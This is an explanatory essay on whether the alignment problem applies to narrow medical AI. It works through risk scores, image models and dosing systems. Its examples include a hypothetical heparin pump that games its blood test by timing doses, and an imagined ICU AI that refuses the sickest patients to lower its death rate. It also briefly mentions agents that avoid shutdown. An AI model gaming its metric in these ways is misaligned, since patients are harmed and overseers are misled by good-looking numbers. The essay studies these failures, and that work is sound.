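# Does the Alignment Problem Apply to Narrow Clinical AI?

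## The alignment problem, and what makes a medical system narrow

The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue what people intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Much of the writing since then concerns general-purpose systems that could one day plan and act in almost any field. But much of the AI in medicine consists of narrow systems, such as risk scores, image readers and dosing controllers, which each do one task with a fixed set of inputs and outputs. Whether the alignment problem applies to them depends on what "alignment" and "narrow" mean, and researchers use both words in more than one way.

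### An imagined heparin pump

Heparin is a drug that slows blood clotting. Too much causes bleeding and too little lets clots form, so hospital staff track its effect with a blood test, the activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT), which measures how many seconds a sample takes to clot. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical automatic pump that sets the heparin dose, keeps learning as it runs, and earns a reward when the test result is in range. The pump might learn to give a pulse of heparin just before each test, which would produce good results without the stable long-term control that the doctors wanted.

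The pharmacology makes this plausible. Staff normally repeat the test every six hours, according to *Pharmacology of anticoagulants used in the treatment of venous thromboembolism*, and *Individual variation in unfractionated heparin dosing after pediatric cardiac surgery* gives the drug's half-life as half an hour to two hours. At most an eighth of a pulse is therefore left after six hours.

Suppose the patient's clotting time is tested four times a day, six hours apart (all the numbers in this paragraph are invented). Each pulse from the pump keeps the patient in range for two hours, and the test falls within those two hours. For the other four hours, the drug has faded and the blood clots too readily. All four tests are good, but the patient is in range for only 8 hours out of 24. Suppose a steady infusion would keep the patient in range for 20 hours, with one of the four tests falling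 in the remaining four hours, when the clotting time drifts. If a good test earns +1 and a bad one −1, the pulses score 4 and the steady infusion scores 2, so a training procedure based only on this score will select the pulses.

This example illustrates most of the basic vocabulary. The *true objective* is what the doctors and the patient want, which is safe clotting all day long. The *proxy* is the measurable stand-in for that objective, in this case the aPTT at the moment of testing. *Specification gaming* means meeting an objective as written while defeating its purpose. When a system trained on a reward does this, the usual term is *reward hacking*, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as maximising the proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation, such as giving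 a pulse when a test is due in ten minutes. The *horizon* is how far ahead consequences count in that choice. A longer horizon wouldn't fix the pump's behaviour, because adding up 28 tests over a week instead of four over a day would only increase the advantage of giving pulses.

The pump is fiction, but Challen and colleagues based it on real research. In 2016 Nemati and colleagues trained a heparin-dosing policy on the records of 4,470 intensive-care patients, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019) recounts, with a 48-hour window for each patient and six dose levels. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the reward they used. With $x_t$ for the aPTT in seconds, it is

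$$r_t = \frac{2}{1+e^{-(x_t-60)}} - \frac{2}{1+e^{-(x_t-100)}} - 1$$

The reward is 1 at 80 seconds, 0 at either edge of the target range (60 and 100 seconds), and about −0.99 at 55 seconds. The formula includes the test result but nothing about the hours between tests, so the proxy has the gap that Challen and colleagues worried about.

Even so, the 2016 policy could not have exploited this flaw in its proxy, because its set of actions was too limited. After each test it raised, lowered or kept the dose, and the rate then stayed fixed for six hours until the next test, so it could not time a pulse.

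### What training optimises

To build a supervised predictor, such as a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, engineers collect past cases with known answers. The program is a function with many adjustable parameters. A loss function scores how wrong its answer is for each case, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. Training therefore selects whatever parameters give a low average loss on cases like those. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, point out that this kind of proxy has two parts, the loss function and the data, and that either can be flawed. Their example of bad data is a cow detector trained on cows in grassy fields, which may rely on the grass and miss a cow on sand. The grass is then a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data without being a sign of the thing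 itself (in medicine, of the disease). Challen and colleagues' comparison of dermatologists with a program that classifies skin lesions shows how a loss function can be flawed. When dermatologists are unsure about a mole, they lean towards calling it malignant, because missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm. Plain accuracy counts each as one error, so training a program to maximize it doesn't encourage the same caution.

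Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards instead of correct answers. At each step $t$ the system receives a description of the patient's state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ from its *action space*, the set of actions available to it, and then receives a numerical reward $r_t$. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, the sum of rewards over time, with later ones counting for less. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the horizon. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and one step every six hours, a reward a day away counts for 66% of its full value and a reward a week away for about 5%. In a video game the system can find good actions by trying things at random. That would be unacceptable on a ward, so medical researchers mostly use *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the system learns its policy from past records without trying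 actions on patients.

The difference that matters most for alignment is that a reinforcement learner's actions change what it observes next. While an image reader's answer doesn't change the X-ray, a dosing policy alters the blood that the next test will measure, so it can score well by influencing the test result. Riachi and colleagues extend this concern to treatment systems that also order tests. Such a system could avoid a bad result by not ordering the blood test that would reveal a worsening infection. They note that medical projects had so far kept the action space small, limiting it to a couple of treatments for sepsis, for example, or to the timing of a patient's removal from a ventilator.

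### Two definitions of alignment

On the broad definition, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua state in almost these words, alignment is about any gap between a proxy and the true objective. The heparin pump and the cow detector both count. A system can be misaligned without deception, since optimising an incomplete criterion is enough. Better training doesn't remove the problem, because a model with the lowest possible expected loss can still fail at something important if the loss barely penalises that failure or the data seldom contain the situation where it matters. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) takes a similar view and argues that older debates have obscured how much misalignment present-day systems already show. *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare* (Ueda, Walston and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example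 of misalignment, a program that ranked patients by the cost of their care.

The strict definition concerns capable agents that pursue goals of their own. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They fear that such systems will learn goals that conflict with human interests and pursue them by gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, which are *instrumental goals* because they help with almost any other goal. They say that a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The heparin pump may not meet this definition, because a policy that amounts to "test soon, so pulse" can earn its reward without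 any model of what the pulse will do.

*Goal misgeneralisation* lies between these two. It means competently pursuing, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Ngo and colleagues borrow an example from a toy environment in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key per box. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting them was always useful. When the researchers made keys plentiful and boxes scarce, the agent kept skilfully collecting keys, even though most no longer opened anything. Ngo and colleagues contrast this with *capability misgeneralisation*, where a system becomes incompetent in new conditions. An image reader that produces nonsense on pictures from an unfamiliar scanner looks more like capability misgeneralisation. The distinction matters in practice because making a system more competent helps with incompetence but can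 make the results worse when the goal is wrong.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the phrase "AI alignment" to research from around 2016 on keeping very advanced systems from taking over. The phrase then spread to other work and took on other meanings. Under one of these, which the paper calls task reliability, a system is misaligned whenever its output falls short of the best possible output in any respect. This is even looser than the broad definition above. It makes every misread X-ray an alignment failure, so "misalignment" means no more than "error", whereas the proxy-gap definition at least specifies a cause.

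Either definition nearly settles the question without any evidence from hospitals. On the broad definition, the alignment problem applies to every learned medical system, because nobody can write "the patient does well" as a loss function and so every system runs on a proxy. On the strict definition, it applies to hardly any, since an image reader has no goals of its own. Because an answer that depends on the choice of definition isn't worth much, it is more useful to study which of these failures occur in clinical systems and how far the harm reaches when they do.

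Keeping the definitions apart also prevents some bad inferences. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that evidence of systems acquiring unintended goals doesn't show that they would disempower humanity. That conclusion requires misalignment in a much stronger sense, such as an agent giving far too little weight to how bad human disempowerment would be. Similarly, a badly chosen proxy in a medical risk score is weak evidence about AI takeover, and a score that poses no takeover risk may still be unsafe for patients.

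Ueda and colleagues draw the severity of the alignment problem as a curve that rises gently across narrow AI and steeply once systems become general and then superhuman. The curve is an illustration, not based on data, and even a less severe problem could affect many patients if many hospitals run the same program. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* holds that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment in open-ended use. That seems right as far as it goes, but it depends mostly on the objective being well specified. The heparin pump had a narrow objective and restricted conditions, and its specification was still wrong.

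### Three senses of "narrow"

People who call a medical system narrow may mean that it does one task, that it has few possible actions, or that it has a short horizon. These properties are easy to confuse because they often go together. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, provide graded scales that help to separate them. Their scale of generality runs from a single speciality to the whole range of human cognitive tasks. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with the kind of surroundings it works in: a simulation, a setting where humans carry out its suggestions, or the physical world. Goal complexity runs from one goal pursued directly to many subgoals that the system has to balance and put in order. Plan length is one rough measure of goal complexity, and it is related to horizon but different from it, since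 a robot may take hundreds of steps in ten minutes. The fourth scale, autonomy, measures how far a system acts without human direction.

Their ratings show that these properties can vary separately. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets the lowest working grade for generality and a low one for efficacy. A Waymo self-driving car is just one grade higher for generality, because it only drives, but it scores 4 out of 5 for both efficacy and goal complexity.

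Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't rate medical devices, but some are easy enough to rate. The surgical robot in the table moves under its own policy rather than a surgeon's control.

| System | One task? | Few possible actions? | Short horizon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reader | Yes. It looks for set findings in one kind of scan. | Yes. It gives a label or a score, and a clinician decides what to do. | Yes. Each image stands alone. |
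| Insulin pump | Yes. It controls blood glucose. | Yes. It gives more or less of one drug, though directly into the body. | Fairly. Hours, perhaps a day. |
| Surgical robot | Mostly. One operation, or one part of it. | No. It can move instruments through tissue in countless ways, some of them impossible to undo. | Short in time, long in steps. |
| Medical chatbot | In its use only. The underlying model can write about nearly anything. | It only produces text, but the text can recommend any action at all. | Usually one reply or one conversation. |

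Only the image reader is narrow in every column. The chatbot's row is the least stable, because it depends on what the chatbot's owners connect it to. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5, an older model that could only chat, below a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to software tools on both efficacy and goal complexity, but rate the two equally on generality. A hospital makes a similar change when it lets its chatbot place drug orders, even if the model stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a medical example of the difference, contrasting an AI that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review with one that administers treatment through connected devices.

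Narrowness can prevent some harms and cause others. Having few possible actions seems protective, as the 2016 heparin policy showed. Doing one task limits the number of places where harm can start, but it also means that effects outside the task aren't counted. Challen and colleagues describe a heparin system that manages its infusions so carefully that they delay the patient's other medicines. A short horizon rules out elaborate long-term plans, but it can also hide later harm. Their automatic ventilator keeps oxygen levels up in the short term but causes lasting lung damage. A longer horizon would help there if the reward also accounted for lung damage.

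### Challen's framework

Challen and colleagues gave the heparin pump example as part of a wider framework that sorts the safety problems of clinical AI by when they expected each one to matter.

| Expected | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short term | Distributional shift | A predictor of kidney injury loses accuracy as disease patterns change. |
| Short term | Insensitivity to impact | A system gets benign lesions right at the cost of an occasional missed cancer. |
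| Short term | Black-box decisions | An X-ray reader has a fault from its training data that shows only after long use. |
| Short term | Unsafe failure mode | A system predicts low risk although relevant data are missing. |
| Medium term | Automation complacency | A busy clinician stops considering alternatives once the system agrees. |
| Medium term | Reinforcement of outmoded practice | Regulators withdraw a drug, and the system has no past data on the alternative. |
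| Medium term | Self-fulfilling prediction | A poor prognosis leads to palliative care, which then confirms the prognosis. |
| Long term | Negative side effects | A ventilator protects oxygen levels and damages the lungs. |
| Long term | Reward hacking | A heparin pump controls the aPTT only at the time of the test. |
| Long term | Unsafe exploration | A heparin pump tries out dangerously large doses. |
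| Long term | Unscalable oversight | An insulin pump needs exhaustive detail about everything the patient eats. |

The long-term problems come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues about machine learning in general. Challen and colleagues linked them to systems that act on their own and keep learning in use. They thought such systems were a long way off in medicine and called the problems "merely theoretical in medicine", though the problems had already appeared in test environments for machine learning.

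Sorting the table by date hides how similar some of the mechanisms are. Distributional shift is a proxy gap in the data, and insensitivity to impact is a proxy gap in the loss function. Under the broad definition, then, alignment failures were already a short-term problem in 2019, but under other names. Other rows fit that definition less well, because automation complacency is a failing of the people around the machine and opacity mostly makes other faults harder to find. No row describes a system that gathers resources or resists shutdown, so nothing in the table meets the strict definition.

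"Merely theoretical" was a reasonable description of hospitals in 2019, when most medical research on machine learning was about supervised diagnosis and the existing reinforcement learning worked from old records. The phrase was less reliable as a prediction of what the algorithms would do once someone gave them a reward and let them set the dose freely, and reward hacking has since appeared in research on insulin control.

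## Risk scores that predict a stand-in for health

A risk score takes a patient's record and returns a number, such as the chance of dying or the likely cost of next year's care. It takes no actions, so it can't time a pulse of heparin before a blood test. Training fits the score to one quantity, the *target*. A score that fits its target very well can still harm patients, because the target differs from what matters to them or because doctors change their treatment in response to the score.

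### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial scores to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score. Outside researchers can rarely inspect commercial software, but this team had the score's inputs, outputs and objective.

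The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The score used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

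The score predicted spending almost equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. They had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia, and at the 97th percentile they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

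Both findings can be true because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system and how doctors perceive Black patients. Black patients also had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they were getting care late.

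An invented example with two patients shows how this works. Rosa and Helen each have the same four chronic conditions, equally severe. Rosa lives near a clinic and sees her specialists regularly, and her care cost $9,000 last year. Helen can't easily get time off work, so she missed appointments and her care cost $7,200. Suppose the score is

$$\hat{C} = 0.6\,C + 900\,n$$

where $C$ is last year's cost in dollars, $n$ is the number of chronic conditions and $\hat{C}$ is the predicted cost for the coming year. Rosa's score is 9,000 and Helen's is 7,920. If the programme takes everyone above 8,500, Rosa gets a nurse and Helen doesn't. Suppose also that both predictions turn out to be exactly right. The training procedure then has no error to correct, and ten times as many records wouldn't help Helen. With the same past spending, she would need a fifth chronic condition to get in.

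If the target were the number of conditions that flare up next year, the two women could expect the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this kind of change on the real data. They trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
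|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of target nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients, but the models differed much less in how well they predicted each other's targets. A developer who compared only overall accuracy could easily have thought the choice hardly mattered.

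A larger rise reported in the same work, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers repeatedly swapped healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which can't be known when a score is calculated, so 46.5% is more useful as a measure of the gap than as a prediction of what a new model would achieve.

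The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. Changing only the model's target, from cost to an index that combined health and cost, cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, so they could have corrected for the score's errors, but they made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test. Choosing the people with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have given 26.9%. Clinicians' overreliance on the score may partly explain the shortfall, though administrative rules also affected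 who could enrol.

This is a clear case of misalignment on the broad definition, because the gap between proxy and true objective is measurable and it affected who was put forward for care. It fits the definition of specification gaming less well. The score met its objective as written and defeated part of its purpose, but nothing in the training searched for a loophole. People chose the target, and their choice was reasonable. Saving money was one aim of the programme, and the Society of Actuaries also judged algorithms by how well they predicted cost when it evaluated ten widely used ones. A more capable learner would have predicted cost more accurately, but this would not have helped Helen.

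### When good treatment hides the risk

A score that predicts death can also go badly wrong, even though survival is much closer than spending to what patients want. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a project about cost-effective care built models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. Hospitals would admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

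The pattern was real. Caruana (2017), a computer scientist who worked on the problem, explains that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner, and that doctors considered those who arrived with pneumonia to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. This worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had kept such patients alive.

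Suppose (with invented numbers) that 5% of asthmatics die under aggressive treatment, that 20% would die if they stayed at home, and that 10% of other patients die under ordinary care. The records contain the 5% and the 10%. They don't contain the 20%, because doctors didn't leave asthmatics with pneumonia at home. A model that fits the records perfectly will therefore rank asthmatics as the safer group. It estimates

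$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual treatment})$$

whereas the decision depends on

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home}).$$

The model predicted the right event, death, but it estimated the risk under the usual treatment rather than without it. Asthma also differs from a shortcut such as the grass in the cow pictures, because patients with asthma really were less likely to die as long as doctors kept treating them the same way. More records of the same kind wouldn't show how likely these patients were to die without that treatment, and Caruana notes that collecting the right data would be unethical.

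The project had also trained neural networks, which ranked patients better than logistic regression, a simpler method. Verma and Gill's (2021) summary of the work gives accuracy figures of 0.86 and 0.77 respectively, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers decided against using the networks on patients. They could have repaired the asthma problem, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't read the networks to find other errors, such as one that might arise if pregnant women also got unusually aggressive treatment. Logistic regression gives each factor a visible weight, which a person can correct.

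In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with models meant to be both accurate and readable. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, lists more patterns that a readable model learned: a history of chest pain, a history of heart disease and an obstructed airway all appeared to lower the risk of death from pneumonia. He adds that the same model is right for an insurer but needs repair before any doctor uses it to choose treatment. The model predicts how many patients will die given the care they usually get, which is what an insurer wants to know. Whether the model is misaligned therefore depends on its use, and testing it on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem.

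Nobody sent an asthmatic home because of the pneumonia model, but a working system has shown a similar dependence on doctors' habits. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes BEACON, a model that predicts circulatory and respiratory failure. Clinicians order blood tests more often when they are worried, and the model had partly learned to use recent testing as a sign of their concern. When a patient's laboratory results became outdated, the score fell from 0.18 to 0.01. A clinician could mistake that for an improvement, when the only change was that nobody had tested the patient recently. The developers had anticipated the effect but failed to detect it before deployment.

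BEACON also seems to have changed the clinical habits that its predictions depended on. In the four hours after an alarm, clinicians ordered tests 74% of the time, compared with 60% in randomly chosen periods. Once people act on a score, new patients' data differ somewhat from the data used to train the model.

### How a harmful score can stay accurate

Doctors knew about this kind of feedback before they had AI. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma. If doctors predict a poor outcome for a patient and withdraw life support for that reason, the patient dies and the prediction comes true. Some of these patients might have recovered, but in the records every one of these predictions looks correct.

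van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens with risk scores. They consider the two usual checks on a score. *Discrimination* is how well it ranks patients, and the usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who doesn't, with ties counting half. *Calibration* is whether the percentages are right, so that of all the patients with a predicted survival of 40%, about 40% survive.

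Their main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to reduce its use of palliative radiotherapy because of the side effects. It decides to keep the treatment for patients most likely to live another six months, and builds a score that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so they get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre is treating the patients who benefit less from it.

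To see what happens to the AUC, suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and radiotherapy does nothing for the slow-growing type but doubles six-month survival for the fast-growing type.

| | Before: the centre treats everyone | After: it treats only slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing, alive at six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing, alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
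| AUC of the score | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the score ranks patients more accurately because the new policy has widened the difference between the two groups. A manager who watched only the AUC would conclude that the score was working better.

The general result covers a score based on one yes-or-no feature, in a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. If the hospital now treats only the patients with the better outlook, and the treatment never makes anyone worse off, the AUC can't fall. So if everyone used to get the treatment and it helped the group that loses it, the score does harm while its AUC stays the same or rises. This is true however accurate the score was initially, so testing it on old records can't rule the problem out.

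The reverse can happen when doctors treat the patients at *highest* risk. Suppose a score identifies people likely to have a heart attack and doctors give them a drug that works. Fewer of them have heart attacks, so their outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients and the score's AUC falls. A hospital could then withdraw the score for losing accuracy, even though the accuracy fell because the score was helping doctors prevent heart attacks.

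A calibration check, by contrast, would detect the change in the radiotherapy example, because the score predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a score is calibrated on the old records and remains calibrated in use, it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A useful score must therefore lose its calibration. On a real ward, a change in the mix of patients could have the same effect, so someone would have to work out the cause.

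The mathematics is sound, but it is much less certain how often it describes real hospitals. Most hospitals treat some patients and not others, and most scores use many features. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful self-fulfilling scores don't require extreme treatment effects. The decision rule in their example also exists in practice. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile, though that alone doesn't show that the score has hurt anyone. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reports some direct evidence from resuscitation, where researchers have observed self-fulfilling predictions affecting survival.

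Such errors can also last for a long time. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. If the rule excluded people who have had stem-cell transplants, nobody would find out if ECMO improved enough to save them, because none of them would get it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced, and looking for patients whose doctors treated them despite a poor prediction. Both methods need records of who saw the score and what they did about it, and both fail where everybody obeys the rule, because there are then no exceptions to learn from.

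### Turning away the sickest

People decided how these scores would be used, and the cancer centre picked a bad rule. A system that could control admissions might find a bad rule by itself. Ueda and colleagues imagine a highly capable hospital AI instructed to minimise deaths in intensive care. It might learn to refuse the sickest patients or transfer them elsewhere, which would improve the statistics without saving anyone.

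Suppose 100 people need intensive care. Eighty of them have a 5% chance of dying there and 20 have a 50% chance, so the unit can expect 14 deaths, a death rate of 14%. If it turns away the 20 sickest, it can expect 4 deaths among 80 patients, a rate of 5%. If 16 of the people it turned away then die on ordinary wards, total deaths rise from 14 to 20, even though the unit's death rate has fallen by almost two-thirds.

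This exploit takes very little creativity, though Ueda and colleagues may be right in general to think that systems that are more creative and better at planning are more likely to find exploits like it. Surgeons and hospitals appear to have found this one in the 1990s, after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national Medicare records to compare patients in those states with patients elsewhere, and found that the report cards led providers to select healthier patients. The report cards also improved the matching of patients to hospitals, but their net effect in the short run was more spending and worse health, particularly for sicker patients.

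The published rates were adjusted for how ill each surgeon's patients were, which should have reduced the temptation to turn away sicker patients. But a surgeon can see frailty that the records don't capture and decline to operate because of it. Such a scheme is also hard to judge by its own figures, since better surgery and healthier patients would both lower the death rate.

The report cards suggest that the hospital AI's failure needs only a measure that matters to someone and the power to choose patients. A risk score can't refuse patients, but an accurate one could help a surgeon protect a published record by showing which patients to avoid. It could do the same for a software agent that managed the admissions list. Patients would then suffer because of the user's goal, even if the score were perfectly calibrated for death and its target had no flaw.

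### Whose goals does the system serve?

Robert Wachter, who chairs the Department of Medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in *Healthcare's Alignment Problem* (2026) that medicine has a bigger alignment problem than an AI tampering with prescriptions or pacemakers, frightening as that would be. He says this problem existed long before AI, because patients, doctors, hospitals, insurers, manufacturers and governments often want different things. Economists call it a *principal-agent problem*, in which the person who makes a decision (the agent) doesn't fully share the goals of the person it is for (the principal). The agent has traditionally been the doctor, but Wachter expects it increasingly to be an AI, which would apply one set of values to a great many patients at once.

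One of his examples is a 45-year-old man who has had back pain for a week, with no worrying signs. Nearly every guideline advises against an MRI scan, because it is expensive and more likely to produce a false alarm than a useful finding. A system might recommend the scan anyway if it were tuned to protect the hospital from lawsuits, or tuned to increase its income when the hospital earns a fee for each scan.

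An AI that serves the patient can still burden the public. Wachter imagines an Alzheimer's drug that slows the disease by a few months and costs $250,000 a year. An AI that considers only the individual patient will recommend it every time, and the public will pay. In his view, most clinical decisions have several defensible answers, so choosing between the best care and the most cost-effective care is a question of values that can't be resolved by better engineering.

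Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School has shown how easily a language model's values can change with the role it is given. *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (Harvard Magazine, 2025) describes the case of a short boy who had low levels of growth hormone and no clear cause. GPT-4 recommended hormone treatment when asked to take the view of a paediatric endocrinologist, but produced a scientific case for refusing it when asked to take the view of an insurance representative.

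Formal definitions of alignment usually take one party's goals as given, so a system that faithfully serves an insurer can count as aligned. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer who consults an AI about whom to treat. The designer gains 1 for treating a patient who benefits, loses 1 for treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 for not treating. An AI is aligned if its objective is to help the designer. With these payoffs, helping the designer also helps patients. But suppose the designer is an insurer that loses 1 whenever it pays for a treatment, whether or not the treatment works. The AI that helps this designer most will advise against treating anyone. It is perfectly aligned by the same definition, though patients who miss out on useful treatment could reasonably object to calling it aligned.

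*Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) reports on a lawsuit in which patients and their families accuse UnitedHealth of using a tool called nH Predict, in place of physicians, to predict when nursing or rehabilitation care should end. UnitedHealth denies using the tool in coverage decisions. A similar suit against Humana alleges that a predictive tool imposed a standard recovery time on people who needed longer.

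A hypothetical insurer might end payment on the date a score predicts. If the insurer wants to pay until each patient has recovered, a score that gives everyone a typical recovery time is misaligned with both the insurer and the patients who heal slowly, and a better prediction target could help. If the insurer instead wants to spend less, the score serves that goal, and the conflict is between the insurer and its customers. Calling that conflict an alignment failure in the software makes it sound like a technical fault and draws attention away from the people who chose the goal.

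One way to tell these situations apart is to show the owner what the system does and see whether the owner wants to change it. By this test, the care-management score was misaligned, since its manufacturer checked the results and began working with the researchers to change the target. The test is imperfect because an owner can feign surprise, and an insurer that has promised to cover necessary care is still bound by that promise even if it prefers a cheaper score. But it shows that Wachter's problem and the proxy problem are separate. In the account by Obermeyer and colleagues, nobody set out to give sicker Black patients less help, and better incentives alone wouldn't have revealed that the cost target was having that effect.

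Wachter offers no measurement to support his claim that conflicts of interest are the *bigger* problem, and it would be hard to make one. The claim is plausible for risk scores, because a score has no goals of its own and people decide how to use it. His remedy, as Owens and Bettelheim describe it, is for AI tools to offer clinicians several recommendations and explain the trade-offs of each. That suits a system that gives advice in words better than one that returns a single number. A score's developers could at least label the number with what it predicts. A doctor who sees "expected spending next year: $7,920" is less likely to mistake it for a measure of how ill Helen is.

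## Diagnostic image models that learn the wrong cue

A diagnostic image model can go wrong even when it is trained on the right target, unlike the care-management score, which went wrong because people gave it the wrong one. Suppose every chest X-ray in the training data is correctly labeled as pneumonia or no pneumonia. A model can still learn to predict those labels from a shortcut, such as the make of the scanner, and its predictions then fail wherever the make of the scanner isn't correlated with the disease in the same way.

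### What the loss function leaves out

During training, the program receives an image and returns a probability $p$ that the patient has pneumonia. The usual loss for that image is

$$-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not. Only the answer and the label appear in the formula. Two programs that give the same answers therefore have the same loss, even if one detects inflamed lungs and the other detects the scanner. Holding back some images for a later test doesn't help if they come from the same hospital, because the same kinds of patients go to the same scanners there.

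Suppose a hospital X-rays 500 patients with a portable scanner, most of them too ill to leave their beds, and 500 with a fixed scanner. In the portable group 400 patients have pneumonia, and in the fixed group 50 do. A program that detects only which scanner was used, and labels every portable image as pneumonia and every fixed image as healthy, correctly classifies 400 + 450 = 850 of the 1,000 patients. A second program that uses only the lungs, and is right 85% of the time for both sick and healthy patients on both scanners, would have the same overall accuracy.

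A third program, which uses both cues, is more accurate than either. In the portable group 80% of patients are ill, so even someone whose lungs look clear has a 41% chance of pneumonia. In the fixed group only 10% are ill, so someone whose lungs look suspicious has only a 39% chance. The most accurate program therefore follows the lungs on portable images and answers "no pneumonia" on every fixed one, which is right 425 + 450 = 875 times. Training on these records favours a program that uses the shortcut.

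Now the hospital changes its habits and puts everyone on one scanner, with the same 450 people ill.

| Program uses | Accuracy before the change | Everyone on the portable scanner | Everyone on the fixed scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner only | 85% | 45% | 55% |
| Lungs only | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Both | 87.5% | 85% | 55% |

When the portable scanner is used for everyone, the first program labels all 1,000 patients as ill, which produces 550 false alarms. The third program still works after that change, but after the opposite change it misses all 450 cases of pneumonia.

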